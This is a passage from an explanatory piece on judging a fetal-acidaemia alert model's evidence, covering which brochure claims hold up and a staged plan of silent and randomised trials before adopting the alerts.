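| The model flagged 80% of babies with acidaemia in these records | Yes, if the brochure adds that the true figure could be anywhere from about 65% to 90% |
| One alert in three is correct | No. Where 1% of babies have acidaemia, it would be about one in 20 |
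| The model detects problems before midwives do | No. The study didn't compare the times of alerts with the times when staff responded |
| The model is safe to rely on when it gives no alert | No. It missed 8 of the 40 affected babies |
| The model prevents brain injury | No. The study didn't measure brain injury, and no midwife saw an alert |

The unit shouldn't switch the alerts on for everyone on this evidence. It can ask four similar units to run the same version of the model, at the same threshold, on their own records. If each of the five units has 40 affected babies, together they will have the 200 that Collins and colleagues recommend. Meanwhile, the unit can begin a silent trial to find out how many alerts come before midwives have called a doctor. If almost none do, the unit can stop the evaluation.

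If the silent trial goes well, the unit can train its staff and obtain ethical approval for a small randomised study in which a computer randomly assigns each flagged woman to have her alert shown to the midwife or hidden. The main outcome could be whether a senior doctor reviews the trace within half an hour. The study needs about 240 flagged women to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in these reviews from 30% to 50%, and recruiting them would take the unit six months. The protocol should set a limit on emergency caesareans and require midwives to keep reading every trace themselves.

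A good result would justify the claim that the alerts bring doctors to the bedside sooner. To find out whether babies benefit, the unit would have to join a larger trial, or a roll-out that introduces the tool to many wards in random order. It should set a date for deciding whether to keep the tool if it has joined neither by then, because most of the alerts will be false, and each false alert takes up a midwife's time and may lead to an operation the woman doesn't need.
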